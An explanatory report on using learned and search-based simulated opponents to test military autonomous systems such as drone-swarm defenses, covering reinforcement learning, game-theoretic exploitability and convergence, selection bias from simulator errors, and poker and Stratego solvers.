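# Learned and Search-Based Opponents for Testing Military Autonomy

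## What a machine-played red force is and what it is used for

A machine-played red force is a simulated enemy whose moves come from software that learns or searches for ways to win. Militaries and researchers use these opponents to test how autonomous systems behave under attack. Autonomous systems are drones, air defenses and other machines that choose some of their own actions. The colors come from wargaming, where blue is one's own side and red is the enemy. In a test, blue is the system under test. The simulator is the program that computes what happens when the two sides act, and the score is a number that represents the outcome.

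Part of the demand for a capable red comes from policy. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems (DoD, 2023) requires testing that gives confidence that these weapons will function against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A simulated enemy that flies the same way whatever blue does is a poor stand-in for such an adversary. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

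### A site under attack

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulates fifty kamikaze drones attacking a site with three protected zones, worth 2, 5 and 10 points, while four aimed weapons try to shoot them down. The simulated space is 200 meters square and 50 meters high, and time advances in steps of a tenth of a second. Blue is the software that picks a target for each weapon. It receives noisy estimates of where the drones are and how much explosive they carry, along with the aim and readiness of its own weapons. The weapons need time to turn and half a second to recharge, so blue cannot stop every drone, and the order in which it targets them matters.

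The score is the damage done as a share of the damage possible:

damage = (sum of explosive power × zone value over the drones that hit) ÷ (the same sum if every drone got through)

Across 500 simulated attacks, a hand-written targeting rule allowed 52% damage on average, while a targeting method trained by practice in the simulator allowed 41%.

Red in this test is scripted. Each drone flies in straight segments between random waypoints, on a path that is fixed before the attack starts and that nothing blue does can change. The drones never wait for the weapons to turn away, and they mass against the zone worth 10 points only by chance. The 41% is therefore good evidence about picking targets in a random swarm, but it shows very little about facing an enemy who has watched the defense work and planned around it.

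*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) has a similar limit. Its designers assumed that attackers would take the fastest route, then tested the defense against attackers that flew in other ways: eight on random courses, one weaving and one curving round the flank. The defense intercepted all ten in the illustrated run. This is a fair check on that one assumption, but the eight attackers on random courses were not trying to win.

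### Ways to supply red

To replace the script with an opponent that tries to win, designers have to decide what red observes, what it can do and what counts as success. The action space is the set of moves the simulator allows. The reward is the number that red tries to raise. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In Palmas's test, a designer would have to decide whether red can see where the weapons point, whether drones can change course in flight, and whether losing drones reduces red's reward. These choices limit what the test can find. For example, Palmas lists decoys as a future addition to the simulator, and no red force can use them until someone adds them.

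**Scripts** need only hand-written rules. They take almost no computing power to run, and when one goes wrong, an engineer can read it and see why. But they are predictable. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, argue that scripted adversaries can teach officers to recognize the exercise instead of adapting to an opponent. Software has the same problem. Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020), in *AI and Wargaming*, a report for the British defense laboratory Dstl, give the example of a Pac-Man player that memorizes a route past ghosts whose movements never vary, but the route is no help on the next level.

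**Human players** need a briefing, an interface and an objective. They bring ideas that nobody programmed into the simulator, but they are slow and scarce. Garinet and Murphy note that a good human red team requires experienced staff and long preparation, and Goodman and colleagues say that runs with people in the loop usually number in the low single figures. People also exploit the rules. Goodman and colleagues describe players who gamble everything on the last turn because the game, unlike a war, is about to end.

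**Reinforcement learning** trains a policy by trial and error. The agent observes the situation, acts, receives a reward and adjusts the policy to make rewarded actions more likely. This takes many trials. Palmas's learned defender, a small network with two layers of 64 units, trained for 80 million steps on 32 copies of the simulator at once. If each step is one tick of the clock, that is about three months of simulated fighting for an attack that lasts seconds. A learning red in the same simulator would need its own training. At the high end, Goodman and colleagues estimated in 2020 that one training run of the board-game program AlphaZero cost more than $250,000, and that DeepMind's StarCraft II agent cost several million dollars, including its development team. They noted that training was already getting cheaper. A trained policy takes little computing power to run, but it may need more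 training whenever the scenario changes.

Many of the best-known game agents learned through self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. Self-play suits military tests poorly because a swarm and an air defense have different moves and goals, so a copy of one cannot play the other. Designers then have to train two policies against each other, which can fail even in a simple contest. In the drone pursuit simulations of *AgilePE* (2026), every training run with plain self-play ended with the pursuer keeping the evader in view more than 90% of the time, which the paper calls a collapse of strategy. *AgilePE* then turned to methods that also train against earlier opponents, and the most developed version reached a capture rate of 0.88 against scripted opponents.

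**Tree search** chooses each move during play by copying the simulator's current state, playing out many possible continuations and picking the move that leads to the best results. The common form, Monte Carlo tree search, divides its effort between moves that have done well so far and moves it has hardly tried. It needs no training and copes better with a new scenario, but it requires a simulator that is fast and easy to copy, and it must repeat the computation at every move. Large action spaces are the main obstacle. A Go player has at most 361 possible moves, while Goodman and colleagues estimate more than ten billion for the commercial wargame Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations. Even in Palmas's small test, assigning each of four weapons to one of fifty drones gives 50⁴, or 6.25 million, combinations. Limiting the search to scripted tactics such as "take cover" speeds it up by orders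 of magnitude, but red can then only recombine what experts have already thought of.

**Evolutionary search** starts with a population of complete plans, scores each by running the simulation, keeps the best, and changes or combines those to make the next generation. The designer must represent each plan as a list of values that can be altered, such as launch times and waypoints. A red force that follows a fixed plan needs no observations during the battle. Testing 100 plans per generation for 50 generations, with 20 runs of each plan to average out luck, takes 100,000 complete battles. Evolutionary search gets less information from each battle than reinforcement learning does, but it can change a plan greatly in one step, and its population can hold several different good plans at once.

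A newer option is to have AI coding agents write the opponent as a program. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), the agents write attack and defense software for a simulated self-driving car and a simulated humanoid robot. The test system freezes both programs before each match, and separate referees judge the result from the simulator's record. Each side then sees its results and the opposing code it faced, and rewrites its program. Testers can at least read the code of such an attacker, whereas a neural network is hard to interpret.

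### Three uses that need different opponents

People use the phrase "testing against an adaptive red" for three different activities: looking for ways in which blue fails, estimating how often blue succeeds, and giving blue an opponent to practice against.

A search-based opponent is better than random sampling at finding a fault in blue, but its win rate can't measure how common the fault is. Suppose that red has 1,000 possible plans, all equally likely, and that blue loses to three of them. Blue's true failure rate is 0.3%. A good search will find one of the three and then win every match with it, so blue will appear to fail 100% of the time. Drawing 100 plans at random gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but about three times in four the sample will contain none of the losing plans.

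Engineers who work on the safety of cars and aircraft already separate these jobs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure, and ties the last to acceptance and certification. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) notes that reinforcement learning, genetic algorithms and tree search can all be used to find failures. Such searches tend to settle on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

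Estimation needs something more, a probability for each thing that red might do:

P(failure) = sum of p(x) over every red behavior x against which blue fails

Engineers can measure the probability p(x) when x is a gust of wind or a sensor error. One method can then serve several purposes. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), for example, also finds individual failures and the most likely failure while estimating the probability of failure. An enemy's p(x) is mostly guesswork, and it changes with what the enemy knows, because an enemy who learns of a plan that defeats blue will use it far more than one time in a thousand. Blue's success rate against red is therefore only as reliable as the assumptions about who red is and what red knows.

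Blue needs to train against an opponent that it can sometimes beat and that attacks in varied ways. If red always wins, blue learns little about which actions were better, and if red always attacks the same way, blue learns to counter only that attack. An opponent used in training is also a poor choice for later tests, because blue has already adapted to it. Under DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, testers keep an independent set of test data away from developers. The manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning, but by the same logic, testers would also hold back some opponents. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) illustrates the need with simulated attacks on computer networks, in which every defender's score dropped significantly against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that the defenders had never met.

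### Real weaknesses, false ones and unlikely ones

When red wins, the testers still have to find out what the win means. Suppose red learns to attack Palmas's site by sending cheap drones up one side until all four weapons point that way, then sending the heavy charges up the other. In that simulator, a weapon takes two seconds to turn half a circle, and a fast drone covers 60 meters in that time. If real weapons turn as slowly and the real targeting software also points them all at the cheap drones, the attack will work on a real site. This is a blue weakness, a flaw in the system under test that also exists outside the simulator, and the remedy is to change blue.

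Now suppose the programmer forgot to make drones collide with one another. Red learns to pack all fifty into the same cubic meter and fly them at the most valuable zone, while the weapons shoot them down one at a time. Real drones flown like that would wreck each other. Red has found a simulator artifact, which is a feature of the simulator that is absent from the real world and that an opponent can use to win. The remedy is to change the simulator. Retraining blue against this attack would do harm, because blue would learn to defend against something that cannot happen.

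Some of red's wins are physically possible but use tactics a real enemy would be unlikely to choose. Red might sacrifice 49 drones in an elaborate pattern so that one more, carrying a small charge, reaches the least valuable zone. Blue really does fail, but a commander with fifty drones would have better uses for them. Such results often come from the reward. If it counts damage to blue but ignores red's losses, red will sacrifice its whole force to do minor damage. Goodman and colleagues warn of the same effect in wargames, where a badly balanced points system can produce implausible play. Other tactics are unlikely because they depend on rehearsing millions of times against an exact copy of blue's software. They can become more likely, for instance if the enemy captures a working system.

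Real cases are harder to tell apart than the invented ones. The learned attacker in *The MAL Simulator* chose a route that took less total time and had fewer steps a defender could observe. That may expose a gap in the defenses, or it may reflect the times the modelers assigned to each step. Ordinary checks on a simulator do not settle such questions. Under DoD's manual, testers should focus validation on how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its environment, but a simulator can pass that check under normal play and still be wrong in the unusual situations that an optimizing red force reaches.

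The main question about these opponents is whether they show what an inventive human enemy would do or only find narrow tricks. A narrow trick can still expose a real weakness in blue that is worth fixing, so the answer matters most when testers want to treat a machine-played red force's failure to win as a sign that blue is safe from human opponents.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this question. Theory can establish what an ideal opponent would do to a fixed blue, including how much it could gain (blue's exploitability), but only in games simple enough to analyze. Laboratory experiments can show whether learned opponents beat strong agents and, with good controls, why. Simulation studies can show whether a search finds plans that analysts had missed, though only within the model. Case reports prove that a given kind of artifact occurs, but not how often. Trials such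 as the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 contest in simulated air combat, can test machine tactics against trained pilots, and flight trials can test them against real physics. Comparisons with people address the question most directly, provided that the people and the machines face the same blue with the same moves available.

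## What theory predicts an optimizing opponent will find

Game theory studies contests in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. It precisely defines "the worst that red could do to this blue" and identifies training methods that are certain to find it in simple games. These results assume that the simulator's scores are correct. When the scores contain errors, statistical theory predicts that red's search will tend to select strategies that the errors make look better than they are, and roughly how strong that tendency will be.

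### Best responses and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Palmas's drone attack would be such a game if a red that learns tried to raise the damage score and blue tried to lower it. Let u(r, b) be red's average score when red follows policy r and blue follows policy b. A policy can be mixed, meaning it chooses among moves at random with set probabilities.

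A best response to b is a red policy that makes u(r, b) as large as possible. An equilibrium is a pair of policies, r₀ and b₀, from which neither side gains by changing alone:

u(r, b₀) ≤ u(r₀, b₀) ≤ u(r₀, b) for every r and b

The score at equilibrium is the value of the game, v. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives the standard formula for it, which rests on a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928:

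v = max over r of [min over b of u(r, b)] = min over b of [max over r of u(r, b)]

In words, an equilibrium red scores at least v whatever blue does, and an equilibrium blue gives up at most v whatever red does. Exploitability measures how far a blue policy falls short of that:

exploitability of b = [max over r of u(r, b)] − v

Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The value is 0, and at equilibrium both sides choose each move a third of the time. Suppose that blue chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A red that always plays paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors:

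½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.25

Red would earn 0 by always playing rock and lose 0.25 by always playing scissors. Paper is therefore red's best response, and blue's exploitability is 0.25 points a game.

An exact best response scores at least as well against blue as any human enemy with the same moves in the same simulator, because it is the highest-scoring of all possible policies, including the human's plan. If testers could compute one and it gained nothing, they would know that no human could gain anything in that simulator either. But a best response need not resemble a human plan, and in large games nobody can compute it exactly. Testers have to train an opponent and measure how well it does. As Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the trained opponent's gain is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might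 gain more.

### Why repeated training can go in circles

Training red against the current blue, then blue against the new red, and so on, can cycle forever without improving either side. In rock-paper-scissors, if blue starts with rock, red learns paper, blue learns scissors, red learns rock, blue learns paper, red learns scissors, and blue returns to rock. Each new policy beats the one before it, but after six rounds of training blue has the same policy it started with.

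Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The strategies can't be ranked from worst to best, so a win over the latest opponent is weak evidence of how a policy would do against the others. Something similar could happen at Palmas's site. Suppose that a massed attack on the most valuable zone beats a defense that spreads its weapons, and that a defense concentrated on that zone beats the massed attack. An attack on the other two zones then beats the concentrated defense, and the spread defense beats that attack. Retraining would move blue back and forth between the two defenses, while a tester who looked only at the latest match would see an improvement every time.

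Some researchers have argued that cycles like this become rarer as players get more skilled. Wang and colleagues trained opponents that beat a superhuman Go program but lose to amateurs, which is evidence against relying on that argument.

### Methods that converge, and what deep learning loses

In **fictitious play**, each side plays a best response in every round to the frequencies of the other side's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies approach equilibrium in any finite zero-sum game, though the moves themselves need not settle. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) analyzes a case of rock-paper-scissors in which play cycles through the three moves forever. Each move is repeated for a run of rounds, and the runs grow by three rounds every cycle, while the frequency of each move approaches one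 third. A tester who kept only the latest policy would have a red opponent that always plays the same move.

Moon lists other games in which the method works, including games where the players' interests coincide and, with some conditions on ties, games where one side has only two moves. The method can fail in games that are not zero-sum. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) recounts Lloyd Shapley's 1963 counterexample, in which each side has three moves. Designers of military tests often give the two sides different goals. For example, if red's reward subtracts the drones it loses and blue's reward ignores them, the game is not zero-sum and Robinson's proof does not apply.

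Convergence can also be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap to equilibrium, the total the two sides could still gain by switching to best responses, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game with ten possible moves a side in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3), even though ties occur only at the first step. Abernethy and colleagues then gave a computer-checked proof that for every whole number k from 2 upward there is a game in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). Halving the gap takes four times as many rounds at k = 2 and 256 times as many at k = 8, where the game has 76 possible moves a side. These games are constructed to be hard, and the gap may shrink much faster in a typical game.

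**The double-oracle method** keeps a short list of policies for each side. Each round, it computes the equilibrium of the smaller game in which both sides can choose only from their lists. It then finds each side's best response in the full game to the other's equilibrium mix and adds those responses to the lists. It stops when neither response does better than that side's current mix. In rock-paper-scissors, if both lists start with only rock, the method adds paper, then scissors, and then stops at an equal mix of all three. The method always ends in a finite game because each round before the last adds at least one new policy, and there are only finitely many to add.

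The supply can be enormous, however. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which each side picks a number and the bigger number wins, with a bonus for winning by exactly one. In equilibrium, both sides pick the largest number available. But because of the bonus, the best response to any list of numbers is one more than the largest on the list, so double oracle climbs only one step per round. If each side builds its number from 20 binary choices, there are about a million numbers, and a random start typically leaves hundreds of thousands of rounds to go. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds have usually produced strong play. Stopping early is still risky, because exploitability can rise from one round to the next. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and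 colleagues, 2022) presents a variant that prevents this.

**Policy-space response oracles** (PSRO) extends double oracle to games too large for exact calculation. It uses reinforcement learning to find responses and repeated simulation to estimate how the policies on the lists score against one another. Each new policy trains against a fixed mix of opposing policies. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Policy Space Response Oracles* that the equilibrium version of PSRO keeps double oracle's guarantee in finite games if training always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists and the process runs long enough.

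Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, rarely meets those conditions. Training adjusts a network in small steps and can stall at a policy that no small change improves, even when a very different one would win. If the winning attack needs a long sequence of moves that earns no reward until the end, the agent may never try it. The estimated scores are also noisy, and the training budget runs out long before the agent has tried every possible policy. Ordinary self-play is even further from meeting the conditions, because both sides change at once and the output is usually the latest network, whereas Robinson's proof applies to the average of all past play. When training finds no improvement, testers can conclude at most, in a phrase Bighashdel and colleagues quote, that "with these resources, we did not refute" the equilibrium.

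An agent can play well without a theoretical guarantee. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a strategy game with hidden information using plain self-play, without a league of past opponents. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These scores do not measure how exploitable the agent is, because nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat it.

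### How search magnifies the simulator's errors

Suppose red has n plans that would all do equally well in reality. The simulator scores each plan at its true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Red picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error because the true values are equal.

To find the average size of that error, measure errors in units of s. The largest of n errors is below x only if all n are below x, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. Differentiating gives the probability density of the largest error, and averaging over it gives

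κ(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the bell curve itself and the integral runs over all x. The simulator overrates the chosen plan by κ(n) × s on average. The integral has no simple general solution, but computers can evaluate it. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it for small n, and DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, do so for some large ones.

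| Plans compared | Average overrating of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 100 | 2.51s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s |
| 10,000 | 3.85s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86s |

If every plan would really do 41% damage and s is 5 percentage points, the best of 10 plans will appear to do about 49% and the best of 1,000 about 57%, with the whole increase due to error.

Part of that error may come from luck in the simulated battles. Testers can reduce this part by running each plan more times, or remove it by scoring the winning plan again on fresh runs. The rest comes from mistakes in the model, which every run repeats, so testers need a different simulator or a physical trial to detect them.

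**Unequal plans.** If some plans really are better than others, search finds real quality as well as error. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, report how this works with three options whose scores have a standard error of 1. When the true values are equal, the chosen option is overrated by 0.85 on average. With a gap of 1 between true values the figure is 0.54, and with a gap of 3 it is only 0.07. For many plans, let d be the standard deviation of their true values. If these too follow a bell curve, a formula that Hu and Tang (2026) use in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* becomes

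overrating = κ(n) × s² ÷ √(s² + d²)

and the chosen plan's real advantage over the average plan is the same expression with d² in place of s² on top. When d equals s, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real and half is error. More search raises both halves together. Red gets better and its score gets less trustworthy.

Hu and Tang checked the effect on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score best on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The errors in these scores came from small samples, though, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic of selection but does not show how large s is in a combat simulator.

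**Related plans.** The simulator's errors on different plans are seldom independent. Two swarm attacks that differ only in launch time will share most of their error, so a thousand such variants count as far fewer than a thousand independent plans. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) handles the same problem by estimating an effective number of candidates. In the extreme case, where the simulator overrates every plan by the same amount, all the scores are wrong but the choice of plan is unaffected. Adaptive search, however, can make the overrating worse. If an evolutionary search finds a plan that the simulator slightly overrates, it will generate variants of that plan, and the simulator may overrate some of them even more.

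Stronger search can lead to a plan that is worse in reality when scoring errors are rare but very large. Programming mistakes can cause such errors. For instance, a simulator that leaves out drone collisions scores a spread-out attack almost correctly but greatly overrates a tightly packed one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if true value and error both follow bell curves, and true value varies more, harder selection keeps raising the true value of the chosen option. But a bell curve makes enormous errors almost impossible, so it describes programming mistakes poorly. The paper also constructs a case with rare, huge errors that tend to occur with low true values. In that case, the true value of the chosen option falls toward its minimum as selection gets harder.

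Even normally distributed errors can mislead a search if they affect only some plans. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which only options of middling value have errors, so extreme selection ends up choosing those options. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a related case in which a model that is accurate overall predicts a large gain, but the option it recommends delivers none. This happens because optimization leads to a region where the model had little data.

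Roboticists have two partial remedies. The first is to train on many versions of the simulator with different masses, friction and delays. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the average overestimate can't grow as the number of versions rises. But varying a drone's mass doesn't help if no version models collisions. The second remedy is to confine the search to behavior that the simulator handles well, such as slow walking for a legged robot. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) points out that such a search can only find behavior that works similarly in simulation and reality. A red force restricted in this way would exploit fewer artifacts, but it would also miss any real tactic that the simulator models badly, and a simulator is most likely to model unusual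 tactics badly.

### Which opponent answers which question

Take again the blue that plays rock half the time. Suppose we estimate from records of past games that the enemy plays rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Three reds then give three different results against the same blue.

| Opponent | Red's gain per game | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | What could red secure against any blue? |
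| Best response | 0.25 | How much could an enemy who knew this blue gain? |
| Likely | 0.05 | How would blue do against the enemy that planners expect? |

The equilibrium red gains nothing when blue plays rock too often. It plays to be safe against every possible blue, so in this game it never tries to exploit a particular flaw. In games with plainly bad moves, it will gain from some of blue's mistakes, but a draw against it does not show that blue is sound. It is more useful for judging the scenario, for example whether four weapons could protect the site even with the best possible software.

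A best response is the right opponent for finding weaknesses in a finished system, and its gain is the figure to use when the enemy may have captured a copy of the system or watched it for months. An enemy without that knowledge would probably do less damage. The search for a best response is also very sensitive to simulator error, because it looks for whatever scores highest against one blue system.

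A likely opponent, meaning one that acts as the enemy probably would, is suitable for forecasting how often blue will succeed if the evidence about the enemy is good. Its moves come from records or doctrine rather than the simulator's scores, so it tends not to seek out simulator artifacts. For the same reason, it will not find tactics that the enemy has not yet invented.

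## Solvers for hidden-information games as models of bluffing

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so a player who has found the best move can make it every time. This doesn't work in games with hidden information. Suppose red attacks a site in two waves, one of armed drones and one of cheap decoys, and blue can't tell which is which. If red always sent the decoys first, blue would save its shots for the second wave, and if red always sent the armed drones first, blue would fire everything at the first wave. Red has to vary the order at random, in proportions such that blue gains nothing by favoring either response. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the poker program Libratus, explain that in such games the value of an action depends on the probability of playing it. Any competitive poker strategy includes some bluffing, for example, but a player who always bluffs will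 lose.

A solver is a program that computes these probabilities from a game's rules and payoffs. The calculation produces the bluffs, so a programmer doesn't have to think of them. Whether they resemble an enemy's deceptions depends on the calculation's inputs, which is easiest to see in a game small enough to solve on paper.

### Kuhn poker by hand

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduces poker to three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Two players each ante one unit and take one card. The first player bets another unit or passes. After a bet, the second player calls by matching it, or folds and loses the ante. After a pass, the second player may bet or pass, and the first player must call or fold in response to a bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

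Calling always loses with a 1 and always wins with a 3. A player with a 2 may as well pass when nobody has bet, because good opponents call only with a 3. After a pass, the second player always bets with a 3. The second player therefore only has to decide how often to bluff by betting with a 1 and how often to call a bet with a 2.

Let q be the probability of the bluff. When the first player has passed with a 2 and then faces a bet, the bettor holds a 1 or a 3, in the ratio q to 1. Folding loses 1 unit. Calling wins 2 units from a 1 and loses 2 to a 3. If one of these were better on average, the first player would always choose it, so the second player sets q to make them equal:

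(2q − 2) ÷ (1 + q) = −1, which gives q = 1/3

One bet in four is then a bluff. The calling probability, c, has to make the first player's own bluffs pointless. With a 1, the first player loses 1 unit by passing. A bluff loses 2 units to a 3. Against a 2, it loses 2 units if the second player calls and wins 1 if the second player folds:

½ × (−2) + ½ × [−2c + (1 − c)] = −1, which gives c = 1/3

The first player has a family of equilibrium strategies. The probability of betting with a 3 can be any number g from 0 to 1, as long as the first player bets with a 1 with probability g/3 and calls with a 2 with probability (g + 1)/3. Passing with a 3 is also deceptive because it hides a strong card, and Kuhn calls this underbidding. In the simplest of these strategies, g = 0, so the first player always starts by passing. The six deals then work out as follows.

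| First player's card | Second player's card | What happens | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Both pass | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | Second bets, first folds | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | Second bluffs a third of the time, first calls a third of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | Second bets, first calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
| 3 | 1 | Second bluffs a third of the time, first calls | +4/3 |
| 3 | 2 | Both pass | +1 |

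The results add up to −1/3, and since the deals are equally likely, the first player loses 1/18 of a unit per hand. Bluffing gives the second player this edge. If the second player bet only with a 3, the first player could break even by passing and then folding every 2. If the second player bluffed with every 1, the first player could call with every 2 and win 1/6 of a unit per hand.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

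Larger games need an algorithm. The standard one for poker, counterfactual regret minimization, finds the probabilities through self-play:

1. Both players begin by choosing at random.
2. At each decision, the program works out what every available action would win on average against the opponent's current strategy.
3. From each of these figures it subtracts what the player's own current strategy wins at that point. It multiplies the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's moves lead there. The result is the action's counterfactual regret for the round.
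4. It adds this to a running total for the action, R(a).
5. It sets the probabilities for the next round by regret matching, which gives each action a share in proportion to its positive total.

p(a) = max(R(a), 0) ÷ [sum of max(R(b), 0) over all available actions b]

If no total is positive, all actions get the same probability.

In the first round of training, both players in Kuhn poker choose at random. If the second player holds a 1 after a pass, passing loses 1 unit, while betting loses 2 units half the time and wins 1 the other half, for an average of −0.5. The current strategy mixes the two equally and averages −0.75, so betting has a regret of +0.25 and passing a regret of −0.25. (Step 3 multiplies both by 1/6, which cancels out of the formula.) Only betting has a positive total regret, so in the next round the second player always bluffs in this situation.

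Suppose that in the next round the first player passes as often as before but calls every bet. Betting now loses 2 units and passing still loses 1. The current strategy always bets, so betting has a regret of 0 and passing a regret of +1. The totals become 0.25 for betting and 0.75 for passing, and regret matching gives

p(bet) = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75) = 1/4

The bluffing rate has gone from 1/2 to 1 to 1/4, while the correct rate is 1/3. The strategy in any single round may be poor, but Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that the average over all rounds converges to an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. Fictitious play has the same property.

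### Adding search and neural networks

Kuhn poker has twelve decision points, counting each card separately. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the usual test for poker programs, has about 10¹⁶¹. Libratus first solved a smaller version of the game that treated similar bets and similar hands as the same. It sorted the 2.4 billion possible hands of the last betting round into 1.25 million groups. The solution was a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. During play, Libratus solved the later rounds again in finer detail.

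Ordinary tree search fails in hidden-information games. Brown and Sandholm show why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player moves first but keeps the move secret. A search that assumes an equilibrium reply gives all three moves a value of zero, so it may always play rock, and a real opponent would then switch to paper. To prevent this, Libratus solved a modified game in which the opponent could, for each hand, either play on or take the payoff predicted by the blueprint strategy. The new strategy had to work against both choices. A third part of the program used the opponents' actual moves to find gaps in the blueprint and filled them.

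In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many for the methods used in poker. Google DeepMind's DeepNash used a trained neural network with essentially no search during play. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which does search during play. It learned by self-play, with large updates to its strategy early in training and small ones later, and a penalty that kept its play random enough to stop the strategies from cycling. A second network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from that network, simulates play from each, and shifts its probabilities toward the moves that did well.

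The size of that shift affects how well the system plays. The network alone had an Elo rating, a measure of skill based on results, of 2,095, and adding search raised it to 2,218. When the researchers removed the penalty for moving away from the network's own choices, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the score without search. According to Sokota and colleagues, the search had overfitted to quirks of the network that other opponents did not share. A red force that searches hard against an imperfect simulator could overfit to the simulator's flaws in the same way.

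### Matches against people

Libratus played four leading professionals over 20 days and 120,000 hands in January 2017, for a prize pool of $200,000. It finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. The professionals had time to look for weaknesses, but the program was repairing itself during the match, so the result is a poor guide to how a fixed system would have performed against them.

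Pluribus, its successor for six-player poker, kept one fixed strategy. Its blueprint took eight days to compute and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. Carnegie Mellon University describes two tests. In the first, two professionals separately played 5,000 hands each against five copies of the program. In the second, the program played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand in the second test, after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 0.025. (The big blind is the larger of the bets that players must make before seeing their cards.) Equilibrium theory did not guarantee this success, because when more than two players each follow an equilibrium strategy, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Designers of agents for Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, have dealt with this problem partly by keeping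 the agents close to human play.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon in April 2022. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, note that most strong players had left the site by then. The opponents also did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for a flaw they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

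Ataraxos faced a harder test. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games against it over three weeks. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt to him, and paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. At the 2025 world championship, it beat visitors 38–2. Training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, and training Ataraxos less than $8,000. The work appeared in *Nature* on September 30, 2026, according to *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026).

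The margins were smaller in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side that calls for more bluffing and risk. Without search, the program beat Niemeijer 26–21 with three draws, a margin that could easily be luck. With search, it beat him 31–14 and drew five, even though he had already played 50 games against a similar version.

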